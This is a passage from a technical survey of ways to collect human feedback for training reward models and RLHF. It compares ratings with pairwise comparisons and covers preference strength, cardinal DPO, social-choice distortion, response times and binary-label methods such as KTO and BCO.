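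The time advantage of comparing is smaller than it seems. As the 2014 paper describes the task, each item appears in one pair, so comparing requires half as many answers as scoring. On that basis, each comparison took between 0.9 and 1.5 times as long as a score.

### How noisy scores must be before comparing wins

A comparison with a lower error rate could still be the worse choice, because it carries at most one bit. To weigh the two, Shah and colleagues gave each kind of answer a model. For comparisons they used one that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Each item has a true quality w. A person comparing items a and b perceives the difference w_a − w_b plus normal noise with standard deviation σ_o, and picks a if the result is positive. This gives

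P(a preferred to b) = Φ((w_a − w_b)/σ_o),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The Bradley–Terry model has the same form with a logistic curve in place of Φ. In the model for scores, a person reports w_a plus normal noise with standard deviation σ_c.

They then compared the minimax risk of the two methods, which is the expected squared error of the best possible estimator in the worst case. Suppose people give n answers about d items, spread evenly over the items or over all the pairs. When n is large, the risk per item is

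- dσ_c²/n for scores, and
- between 0.0008κ·dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²)·dσ_o²/n for comparisons.

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ_o)·(1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), and B is the largest size a quality can have. The error depends on n and d in the same way for both methods, so collecting more answers doesn't change which method is better. That depends only on the noise levels and the range of qualities.

The theorem reveals little about where the boundary lies. Since κ is always below ¼, it doesn't guarantee that comparing is better unless scores are at least nine times as noisy as comparisons, or that scoring is better unless scores have less than about a seventieth of the noise of comparisons. The 2015 paper leaves the exact boundary for future work.

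When the items are close in quality relative to the noise, the best large-sample estimate of their difference from one comparison has an effective variance of πσ_o²/2. Spreading n comparisons evenly over all pairs then gives an error of about (π/4)·dσ_o²/n per item, so comparing is more accurate than scoring if σ_o is less than about 1.13σ_c. Someone who compared two items by privately scoring both, with independent noise in each score, would have a σ_o of 1.41σ_c, and scoring would be more accurate. Comparisons are therefore the better use of n answers only if seeing the items side by side removes more than a fifth of that noise. Miscalibration makes this requirement easier to meet, because differences between reviewers' scales add to σ_c when developers assign answers to reviewers at random.

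Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values in three of the tasks from the answers of five workers at a time. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, to measure how well the estimates ordered the items. Comparisons gave a better order than numerical answers in all three tasks, with a tau of 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling mistakes, 0.55 against 0.09 for city distances and 0.51 against 0.30 for piano notes. Comparisons also halved the squared error of the estimates for distances and reduced it slightly for notes, but the two methods were about equal for spelling mistakes. The researchers had to rescale the estimates to the true range before measuring this error, because comparisons alone don't give units.

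The 2015 paper repeats these estimates unchanged. A tau of 0.09 for scored distances is hard to reconcile with the revised error rate of 20% and fits the earlier 46% much better, so the result for distances deserves less weight than the others.

### The same people using both methods

The Mechanical Turk workers either scored or compared, but in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts do both. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as brush technique and composition, and also compared pairs of paintings on the same aspects. The researchers turned each expert's ratings and comparisons into rankings and measured how well the experts' rankings agreed on a scale from 0 to 1 (Kendall's W). Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons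 and 0.697 for ratings, and comparisons produced higher agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and aspect. The gap tended to be larger for subjective aspects such as artistic conception.

The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but the advantage of comparisons remained when Zhao and colleagues equalized the numbers. Some of it may come from the coarse rating scale, since fifty paintings with only five possible scores must include many ties. The experts may also share a bias, in which case they could agree without being accurate. The closest test of accuracy used paintings that the experts had sorted into high, medium and low quality through discussion. Given one painting from each group, rankings from comparisons put the three in the right order 92% of the time, compared with 86% for ratings.

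Comparisons couldn't show what a 4 meant, or whether the best landscape was better than the best figure painting. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the order from the comparisons and the scale from the ratings, although the ratings were less consistent overall. They picked paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, used them as anchors, and fitted a curve that converts each painting's position in the comparisons to a score between 1 and 5. With the anchors, two different ways of computing the positions gave almost the same scores. Without them, the average error on the five-point scale rose from 0.16 to 0.28.

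People's ratings of language model answers sometimes barely match their rankings of the same answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compares the two using 500 pairs of answers. They implied different preferences about 60% of the time. Ties account for some of this, since 41% of the rating pairs and 31% of the rankings were ties. But with those tie rates, completely unrelated ratings and rankings would still agree about 33% of the time, not far below the observed 40%. When the ratings did favour one answer, they matched the ranking more often than they contradicted it.

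The annotators' explanations suggest that people seemed to prefer different things when rating than when ranking, so noise wasn't the only cause. Someone rating a single answer may check it against the request, while someone comparing two answers may notice whichever quality separates them. If so, the methods differ in what reviewers pay attention to, not only in how noisy the judgments are.

Comparisons are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people repeated 75 comparisons between answers from AI systems that remember their users. They chose the same answer both times in only 68% of cases, and less often when their first preference had been slight. High agreement may just mean that the pairs were easy. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people agreed almost unanimously on which of two captions fitted its image better, but the quality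 gap was often large. An error rate for comparisons is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how close in quality the pairs were.

### What scores add when nobody knows the scales

Wang and Shah proved that scores can contain useful information beyond the ranking even when reviewers' scales are unknown, contrary to what many researchers have concluded. Their basic case has two answers and two reviewers, and a coin toss decides who scores which answer. An adversary may choose both answers' true qualities and both reviewers' scales, which can be any increasing functions. The learner sees the two scores and has to name the better answer. No reviewer has seen both answers, so a learner limited to rankings has none to use and can only guess, which makes it right half the time.

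Wang and Shah say that a rule strictly uniformly dominates guessing if its expected error is lower for every combination of scales and qualities the adversary could choose. Their Theorem 1 states that no deterministic rule does this. Always trusting the higher score fails when one reviewer only gives scores above 0.6 and the other only gives scores below 0.4, because the higher score then always comes from the lenient reviewer, who is scoring the better answer half the time. Any other deterministic rule must pick the lower-scored answer for some pair of scores. The adversary can then give both reviewers the same scale and choose qualities that produce those scores, which makes the rule wrong at least half the time.

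Theorem 2 states that a randomized rule can dominate guessing. The designer chooses any strictly increasing function w that turns a gap between scores into a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If the scores differ by g, the rule picks the higher-scored answer with probability

(1 + w(g))/2,

and the other answer otherwise. A small gap leads to something close to a coin toss, and a large one makes the rule trust the scores more.

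Suppose w(x) = x/(1 + x), and the lenient reviewer would give the better answer 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while the strict reviewer would give them 0.4 and 0.1. The coin toss leads to one of two cases.

| Lenient reviewer scores | Better answer's score | Worse answer's score | Gap | Chance of picking the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The better answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | (1 + 0.444)/2 = 0.722 |
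| The worse answer | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | (1 − 0.231)/2 = 0.385 |

The two cases are equally likely, so the rule is right 55.3% of the time. Trusting the higher score gives the right answer in only one of them, or exactly 50% of the time.

The rule works because the misleading gap is always smaller than the correct one. Subtracting the worse answer's score from the better answer's gives 0.8 in one case and −0.3 in the other, for a total of 0.5. This equals the sum of the gaps within each reviewer's own scores, which are 0.2 for the lenient reviewer and 0.3 for the strict one. Both reviewers score the better answer higher, so the total is positive for any pair of increasing scales. If one case misleads, the other must therefore have a larger gap in the right direction, and the rule gives more weight to larger gaps. Wang and Shah relate this to a puzzle in which a player sees one of two unknown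 numbers and has to guess whether it is the larger. In 1987 Thomas Cover found a randomized strategy that wins more than half the time whatever the numbers are.

The result extends to more reviewers and more items. If half of a group of reviewers score one answer and the rest score the other, comparing the mean or median scores doesn't strictly dominate guessing, however many reviewers there are. A method that does strictly dominate guessing pairs reviewers from the two halves, applies the randomized rule to each pair and takes a majority vote. Wang and Shah also consider ranking many items when each reviewer scores only two. Their method starts with an order that fits every reviewer's own ranking. Where neighbouring items could be swapped without contradicting any reviewer, it applies the randomized rule to scores from two different reviewers. If all orders are equally likely beforehand,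 this recovers the full true order more often than any method that uses only the rankings.

But the improvement can be tiny. Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the two answers 0.71 and 0.70, and the strict one 0.11 and 0.10. The gap between the reviewers' scores is then 0.61 if the lenient reviewer scores the better answer and 0.59 if the strict one does, and the rule is right only 50.2% of the time. The rule is guaranteed to beat 50%, but not by any minimum margin. Because it protects against arbitrary scales, it is also less accurate than trusting the higher score when the reviewers are well calibrated. In a simulation where both reviewers reported the true values, the randomized rule made about a quarter fewer errors than guessing, while trusting the higher score would have made none. When one reviewer added a full point to every score, the randomized rule made 9% fewer errors than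 guessing. A developer who has good reason to think that reviewers share a scale should not use the randomized rule.

The proof also needs each reviewer to score better answers higher. Wang and Shah extend the guarantee to noisy scores, but they say their setting is careful work such as peer review. In quick paid tasks, people's scores may contradict their own rankings, as they often did in the 500 pairs of language model answers, and a larger gap between scores is then no longer reliable evidence. The theorem therefore disproves the claim that unknown scales make scores useless, but it doesn't address the objection that hurried people score badly.

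### Training only on the order

A reward model can avoid most of these problems if its training needs only the order of the answers. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that a reward model needs only order consistency, meaning that it predicts a higher reward for whichever of two answers is truly better. Any increasing transformation of the true reward meets this condition. If a system writes 500 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, it will keep the same one under every such transformation.

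This lets them replace the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier. They split each comparison into two examples, label one answer a winner and the other a loser, and train the classifier to predict the label from the prompt and that answer alone. The reward is the predicted log-odds that the answer is a winner. This method discards both the size of the preference and the quality of the competing answer, because an answer that lost to an excellent rival gets the same label as one that lost to a poor rival.

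Sun and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 40,000 comparisons and varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifier held up better as errors increased. Error rates like those in the human studies above would favour the classifier. But the labels came from another reward model with random mistakes added, so they had none of the shared biases of human reviewers. The researchers also measured success by choosing the best of 500 answers to each prompt. That choice depends only on order, so the test could not have revealed any harm from losing preference strength, which matters when training has to trade off gains on different prompts.

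They also prove that a model which reproduces nearly all the annotators' choices will put most pairs in the true order. The proof assumes that annotators are right more than 90% of the time on nearly every pair, but people who change their minds in a third of repeated comparisons don't meet that condition.

Developers can also collect ratings and keep only their order. Kharyal and colleagues do this for simulated robots. A person watches one clip at a time and puts it in a class, such as bad, neutral or good. In each training step, the method

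1. takes one clip from each class,
2. adds up the predicted rewards over each clip, with later rewards counting for less,
3. ranks the clips by these totals, using a smooth version of ranking that lets the error guide changes to the reward model, and
4. computes the average squared difference between each clip's rank and its class.

Suppose three clips belong to classes 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67, and it falls to zero once the first and third clips swap places. An earlier method for learning from ratings set boundaries between the classes and pulled every clip towards the middle of its class. That treats the classes as intervals of a fixed width, though the rater never gave any widths. The ranking loss uses no boundaries, so raters can add or merge classes as their standards change.

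Ratings give many more ordered pairs than the same number of comparisons. A hundred ratings spread evenly over five classes order 4,000 pairs of clips, while a hundred comparisons order only a hundred. The 4,000 are not independent, since one careless rating affects 80 of them, and the Mechanical Turk results suggest that each is less reliable than a direct comparison. But a hundred ratings require watching half as many clips as a hundred comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people found rating less demanding than comparing, contrary to the usual view.

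They prove that, if the ratings contain no errors and the model can represent the person's true reward, the reward functions that minimize the loss are exactly those that order the classes correctly. The true reward is therefore always among the solutions, but minimizing the loss doesn't single it out, and the solutions can differ in how much better they rate one clip than another.

With simulated ratings, robots trained with the method performed as well as or better than robots trained with three methods based on comparisons. With human ratings, Kharyal and colleagues compared it only with the earlier rating method. Participants gave 100 ratings in each of one or two tasks, and robots trained on the new method's rewards learned faster and performed better in both tasks than those trained on the earlier method's. Because no participants made comparisons, the study doesn't show whether people's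 ratings train robots better than their comparisons would.

The researchers trained a separate reward model for each participant, so they never had to combine one person's four classes with another's twelve. If a developer pooled the ratings and drew one clip from each class regardless of rater, the model would be trained to rank one person's 3 above another's 2. Miscalibration would then return, even though the method uses only the order of the ratings. The developer could avoid this by drawing all the clips in a training step from the same person's ratings.

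## What a ranking leaves out about how much better

Training changes a language model's answers to many prompts at once, and improving some answers can make others worse. A developer who knows only which of two answers is better for each prompt can't tell which improvements justify making other answers worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 test prompts through a DPO run. The loss, which measures how badly the model reproduces people's choices, fell on average but rose for 27% of the prompts. The training data contained no information about which prompts mattered more.

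In one example, two models answer three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error in one answer, while Model B improves the spelling and style of the other two. B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the overseer values the medical correction at 100 and each style fix at 0.2, A is far better overall.

### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can pick the best available model for every possible overseer and every set of available models. The proof needs just two prompts:

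1. A developer must choose between models A and B. A gives the better answer about a drug dose, B writes the better cover letter, and they are otherwise identical.
2. A pharmacist and an editor agree on both comparisons. The pharmacist cares more about the dose and prefers A overall, while the editor cares more about the letter and prefers B.
3. Because they agree on every comparison, they produce identical data. Any algorithm that receives only those data must choose the same model for both.
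4. That model is the wrong one for either the pharmacist or the editor.

More comparisons wouldn't help, since the pharmacist and the editor would agree on those as well. The developer has only one overseer and can't tell from the comparisons whether that person has the pharmacist's priorities or the editor's.

Ranking data lack a common scale across prompts. Under four standard axioms about preferences between models, a model's value to the overseer is the sum of its expected rewards over all prompts. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to one prompt doesn't affect how models compare, because every model has to answer that prompt. Multiplying the rewards for that prompt alone by ten can change which model is best, even though the order of the answers stays the same.

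The theorem describes the worst case. It doesn't apply when one available model is best on every prompt, and it gives no estimate of how often an algorithm will choose the wrong model or how much worse that model will be. In one of Whitfill and Slocum's experiments, DPO chose the right model 83% of the time without any information about strength of preference. The theorem also assumes noiseless data, in which an overseer who prefers an answer chooses it every time.

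### How noise reveals strength

Real choices are noisy, and under the Bradley–Terry model a learner can infer how strong a preference is from how often the overseer chooses each answer. An overseer who values a style fix at 0.2 will prefer the improved answer only 55% of the time, but will choose the medical correction almost every time. A perfectly consistent overseer with the same values would choose the better answer every time for all three prompts, so the learner could not tell which improvements the overseer valued more.

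In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that earn rewards over a sequence of steps. For each kind of feedback, they work out which reward functions would produce the same data, however much is collected. The feedback is good enough for a given purpose if all those reward functions lead to the same result.

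| Feedback | What it leaves undetermined about the reward |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of any stretches of behaviour, with Bradley–Terry noise | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| The same comparisons without noise | Also the overall scale and, in some environments, everything except the order of rewards and which ones are zero |
| Comparisons of complete runs, with Bradley–Terry noise | The rewards of unreachable steps, and changes that shift every run's total by the same amount |
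| Noiseless comparisons of lotteries over complete runs | The same, plus the overall scale |

Suppose an overseer prefers A to B and B to C, and we set the value of A to 1 and of C to 0. We then offer a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The value of B is the p at which the overseer is indifferent between the two. Rankings of lotteries can therefore reveal how strong a preference is, even when the overseer's answers contain no noise. But these questions can be hard to answer. The overseer in the medical example would be indifferent between one certain style fix and a 1 in 500 chance of the medical correction, and few people could say with confidence whether their own figure was 1 in 500 or 1 in 50.

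Strength of preference also matters for a single decision whose outcome is uncertain. An agent that knows only that A is better than B and B is better than C can't tell whether B is better than a coin toss between A and C. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues find that noiseless comparisons of ordinary outcomes aren't always enough to work out the best policy, though most of the other kinds of feedback they study are.

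### Why choice rates can mislead

Skalse and colleagues warn that their result for noisy comparisons relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that either condition holds. Nearly 100% of the time, people will choose an answer without an obvious spelling error over one with it, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

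Enough repeated comparisons could separate a preference rate of 99% from one of 99.99%, but the number needed grows exponentially with the reward difference. Estimating that difference with a standard error of half a unit takes about 38 comparisons if the true difference is 2, about 600 if it is 5, and about 88,000 if it is 10. Even then, the rate would measure how often people make mistakes, which depends on how easy the error is to notice. A wrong dose is easier to overlook than a glaring misspelling, so the misspelling could appear to be the more serious error.

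Their other objection is that most datasets contain each pair of answers only once, and nobody can estimate a rate from one choice. This is less decisive, because a reward model pools information from many similar pairs. If warmer answers win 60% of the time across thousands of prompts, the model can learn roughly how much people value warmth. It can't do this for a rare kind of error, which appears in too few pairs.

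Near-certain preferences also make the model's predictions sensitive to small changes in its estimates. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) considers two reward models trained on comparisons of answers i and j with a third answer, k. Both learn that people choose k over j 2% of the time. One puts the chance of choosing i over k at 99.99% and the other at 98.01%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first implies that people will choose i over j 99.5% of the time, and the second implies 50.1%. A difference of about two percentage points in one estimate, too small to notice in most datasets, changes the prediction by about 49 points.

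People's inconsistency may not be random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions in two datasets. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A reward model that estimates how strong a preference is from how often people choose each option would also build this bias into its rewards.

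### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking for strength directly. Annotators see two answers, pick the better one, and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Money provides a common scale, since $5 is worth five times as much as $1 whatever the prompt. Training then minimizes

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²,

where w is the stated payment for replacing answer y with answer y′. In cardinal DPO, their version of DPO, the reward is the usual log-ratio between the language model and its starting point. Ordinary DPO counts each pair as one win, whereas cardinal DPO tries to make the gap between the two answers match the payment. They prove that a reward model trained on accurate payments for every pair leads to the best available model, assuming that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the overseer.

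Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, gave more than 25,000 such judgments. They reported that stating a payment added about 6–10% to the time per pair. In one pair with a high value, 6.34, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low value, 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family", and the better one was only more formal and informative. Some values are not in dollars, because the researchers also asked how an improvement compared with a reference improvement worth 1.

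They divided each annotator's values by that annotator's standard deviation to correct for miscalibrated scales. This works if all five annotators saw similar mixtures of minor and serious errors. If one saw a larger share of serious errors, the correction would make those errors look smaller.

Whitfill and Slocum offer two more pieces of evidence that the payments contain information the Bradley–Terry model misses, but neither is strong. They observe that the payments have a sharper peak and thinner tails than the logistic curve. But the Bradley–Terry model assumes only that the errors around each pair's true gap are logistic, and it assumes nothing about how the true gaps vary from pair to pair. They also found that a model trained on payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. Some of that advantage would arise even if the payments were mostly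 noise, because training on squared error pulls uncertain predictions toward the average payment, while training on choices doesn't.

Annotators only stated what they would pay, but Whitfill and Slocum cite economic research that found no major difference between stated and real payments. Dividing by the standard deviation would remove the error if annotators overstated every payment by the same factor, but not if they overstated payments only for some kinds of improvement, such as accuracy, which people may value more in principle than in practice. Annotators also have nothing at stake in a stranger's medical question, so they may offer little for a correction that could save the stranger's life.

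The payments are also noisy. Several annotators judged a small set of pairs, and they agreed only about 67% of the time. Each training pair had a single annotator, so the researchers couldn't average out this noise.

### Three experiments with payments

In the first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so it was practical to ask annotators which model they preferred overall. The annotators also gave a choice and a payment for each prompt, which DPO and cardinal DPO used to set the mix of the two models. Whitfill and Slocum counted a method as right if it put more weight on the model the annotator preferred. Cardinal DPO was right in 90.3% of the 401 trials and DPO in 83.3%.

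The two methods chose different models in 48 trials. Cardinal DPO was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16. The totals exceed 48 because both methods counted as right when the annotator had no preference, which must have happened 12 times. Without those ties, cardinal DPO was right 32 times and DPO 4 times. This is the most direct evidence that payments help with the problem in the theorem. But the researchers had piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so the true advantage may be smaller.

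The second experiment used real training with simulated feedback. An existing reward model supplied the "true" reward of each answer. For each pair of answers, cardinal DPO received the exact difference in reward, while DPO received only its sign. Cardinal DPO reached a 50% higher average reward and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. The two methods did about equally well on pairs with small reward differences, and cardinal DPO's advantage increased as the differences grew.

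This comparison favours cardinal DPO in two ways. Its measurements of preference strength contain no error, whereas any human's would. The choices given to DPO also contain no error, which removes the inconsistency that the Bradley–Terry model uses to infer strength. A fairer test would add realistic noise to both the measurements and the choices.

The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the annotators' real judgments. The first five rows of the table show how often each trained model ranked a pair of answers the same way the annotator did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another language model, judged how important each difference was and whether it was one of substance or style.

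| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO got no more pairs right overall than DPO, but it did better on the ones that people would pay more for. It did worse on style, as expected if annotators care less about style and the method gives it less weight. The style figures could come from as few as nine pairs, with DPO getting six right and cardinal DPO five, so how much worse it did is uncertain.

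The absolute results are poor. An accuracy of 51% is barely better than guessing. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Whitfill and Slocum describe the improvement as almost 55% more wins, but both models lost to GPT-4 more than nine times out of ten. The results also depended heavily on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When the penalty's weight was cut to a tenth, cardinal DPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%. When it was raised to two and a half times the original, both fell to 34%. Cardinal DPO led on the payment-weighted measure at all three settings, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

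### Comparisons pooled from people who disagree

So far the overseer has been one person, or a group with the same values. When people want different things, even knowing exactly how often they choose each answer may not be enough to tell which answer is best for them on average. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the example of an answer that is chosen over another 50% of the time. Everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer the first answer and half the second.

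Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into group decisions, measures the possible loss by distortion. This is the worst-case ratio of the average benefit people would get from the best policy to the average benefit they get from the policy chosen using their comparisons. With a distortion of 2, people might get only half of what was possible. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate distortion when each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with that person's own values. A person's benefit from answer x, written u(x), lies between 0 and 1. Their chance of choosing x over y is a logistic function of β(u(x) − u(y)), so a larger β means more consistent choices.

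Suppose β is 5. For a fifth of users, answer a is worth 1 and every other answer is worth 0. For the rest, a is worth 0 and the others are worth 0.1 each. The minority chooses a over any other answer 99% of the time, and the majority chooses it 38% of the time. Together they choose it 50% of the time, so a looks no better than the others. But its average benefit is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. The logistic curve flattens for strong preferences, so the minority's strong preference counts for much less than the benefit would justify, while the majority's weak preference counts almost in full.

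If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. That is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. As with a single overseer, more consistent choices reveal less about strength, and the possible loss grows.

One method achieves this limit. Nash learning from human feedback doesn't fit a reward. It looks for a policy whose answers people would choose at least half the time over those of any other permitted policy. The proof relies on two straight lines that bound the logistic curve. With L = 1/4, the curve's slope at zero, and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β, where σ is the logistic function, the chance that a person chooses x over y is at most

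½ + β(L·u(x) − ℓ·u(y)).

Averaging over people gives the same bound for their average benefits. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the best permitted policy, so L times its average benefit is at least ℓ times the best policy's. The distortion is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals the formula above.

RLHF gives no such guarantee. With unlimited comparisons and no penalty for drift, it picks the answer that wins most often against a randomly drawn alternative, and its distortion is at least about β when β is large. With the penalty, its distortion can grow exponentially. Suppose β = 10 and there are three answers, a, b and c. Almost everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but one person in 5,000 values only b, at 1. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because the few people who value b usually choose it over c. If nearly all comparisons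 involve c, the fitted reward puts b above a. If the starting model almost never produces c and the penalty prevents it from learning to, RLHF will favour b, although a gives people about 500 times as much benefit on average.

That example requires c to appear tens of thousands of times more often than a or b in the comparisons, but hardly ever in the model's answers. Distortion describes what could happen rather than what usually happens. Still, Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' choices, fits the same kind of statistical model to choices made by people with very different needs. Its top-ranked language model could therefore be much less useful to the average user than one ranked below it.

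Some of the loss comes from discarding information that developers already have. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers who collect several votes on a pair keep only the majority's choice and treat the split as noise. A 5–4 vote and a 9–0 vote then look the same. Recording who made each comparison can also help. Under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, developers can work out what kinds of people the population contains from two comparisons per person, or from questions that ask for the best of three answers.

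Richer questions needn't take more time overall. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulated people teaching a system to classify words as positive or negative. The system needed 1,310 questions to reach 75% accuracy with yes-or-no labels, but only 468 when people were asked to pick and label the most positive or negative of four words. At the speeds the researchers measured in real people, the richer questions would cut the total time by almost half.

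### Response times and agreement

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, and recording the time costs almost nothing. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which evidence builds up in a person's mind until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward difference r, with random fluctuations along the way. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) had used the same model for a system that selects its own questions. With the choice coded as +1 or −1 and the thresholds at a distance of 1,

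r = average choice / average decision time.

Response times remain informative when people almost always choose the same option. If r is 3, people choose the better option 99.8% of the time, and if r is 5, they choose it 99.995% of the time. It would take thousands of choices to tell these apart. But the average decision time falls from 0.33 to 0.20, which is much easier to measure. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while adding response times avoids this exponential growth.

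The experiments confirm this only for simulated choices and response times that follow the model exactly. With real text, researchers would first have to subtract reading time, which varies with the answers. Like choice rates, response time also measures how obvious a difference is rather than how much it matters. A reviewer can reject a misspelling at a glance but may need several minutes to check a dose.

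In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) make the weaker assumption that, for the same annotator, a faster choice usually means a stronger preference. Their method ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward differences to the faster ones. It can use any other sign of preference strength in the same way. With simulated response times, it needed 61–83% as much data to match the Bradley–Terry model.

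They then tried three signs of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset of real comparisons between language model answers with four annotations per pair. Response time didn't help, possibly because the recorded time included filling in other fields. Using annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference raised the score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Using the level of agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points and matched the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.

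Agreement did best even though no annotator had to report how strongly they preferred an answer. This supports the idea that variation in choices contains useful information, but agreement among four people, like other choice rates, doesn't show how much better one answer is. All four will reject a misspelling, just as they will reject a dangerous dose they notice.

### Margin labels

Many datasets already contain labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". To use them, Meta's Llama 2 team added a margin m to the Bradley–Terry loss, which became

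−log σ(Δ − m),

where Δ is the predicted reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. As *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) recounts, one version set m to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The loss stays high until the reward difference exceeds the margin.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) instead multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength, giving −m log σ(Δ). When the model ranks a pair correctly but underestimates the gap, with Δ at 1 and m at 3, the scaled loss is smaller than the margin loss, at 0.94 compared with 2.13. When the model gets the order badly wrong, with Δ at −3 and the same m, the scaled loss is larger, at 9.15 compared with 6.00. Scaling therefore puts more weight on ordering important pairs correctly and less on matching the exact size of the gap. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses the scaled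 loss for its reward models because it had worked better than both the ordinary and margin versions in earlier tests.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* argues that neither loss comes from a model of how people assign these labels. Designers choose the numbers by hand, so a label of "significantly better" counts three times as much as "slightly better" whether or not annotators mean that. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, the medical correction is worth 500 style fixes. With weights of 3 and 1, the correction would still outweigh two style fixes, but four style fixes would outweigh the correction.

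## How many categories to keep, from thumbs up or down to graded labels

A person who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down judges one answer instead of comparing two. These binary labels are easy to collect because people give them while using a product. They can also record that two answers are both unacceptable, for example because both recommend a dangerous dose, whereas a comparison would still produce a winner. But they don't show which of the approved answers are better than others, or which of the rejected ones are worse. Extra categories restore some of those distinctions, but the overseer has to make finer judgments.

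### Learning from one answer at a time

DPO raises the reward of a chosen answer relative to the rejected one. An answer labelled on its own is not paired with another, so its reward must be compared with something else. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) borrows a reference point from prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from such a point. The paper's method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), pushes the rewards of approved answers above a reference point z and those of rejected answers below it. BCO, the method in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024), does the same with a different loss and a different z. In both methods, the reward r is the log-ratio from DPO, and σ is the logistic function.

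| Method | Loss for thumbs up | Loss for thumbs down | Reference point z |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 1 − σ(r − z) | 1 − σ(z − r) | Estimated drift from the starting model, never below zero |
| BCO | −log σ(r − z) | −log σ(z − r) | Halfway between the average rewards of approved and rejected answers |

Measuring exactly how far the model has drifted from its starting point would be slow, so KTO uses an estimate, z. It pairs each prompt in a batch with an answer to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. If a crude change raises the rewards of approved answers but also moves the model far from its starting point, z rises too and cancels the gain. The model then has to learn what specifically made those answers good.

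BCO's loss has a direct link to DPO's. Take an approved answer with reward r₁ and a rejected answer to the same prompt with reward r₂, and write a = r₁ − z and b = z − r₂. The two BCO losses add up to

log(1 + e^−a) + log(1 + e^−b) = log(1 + e^−(a+b) + e^−a + e^−b).

The DPO loss for the pair is log(1 + e^−(a+b)), because a + b = r₁ − r₂. BCO's total is always larger because of the extra terms e^−a and e^−b, whose sum is smallest when z is halfway between the two rewards. The total is therefore an upper bound on the DPO loss, but as Jung and colleagues acknowledge, lowering the bound does not necessarily lower the loss.

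### A badly placed reference point

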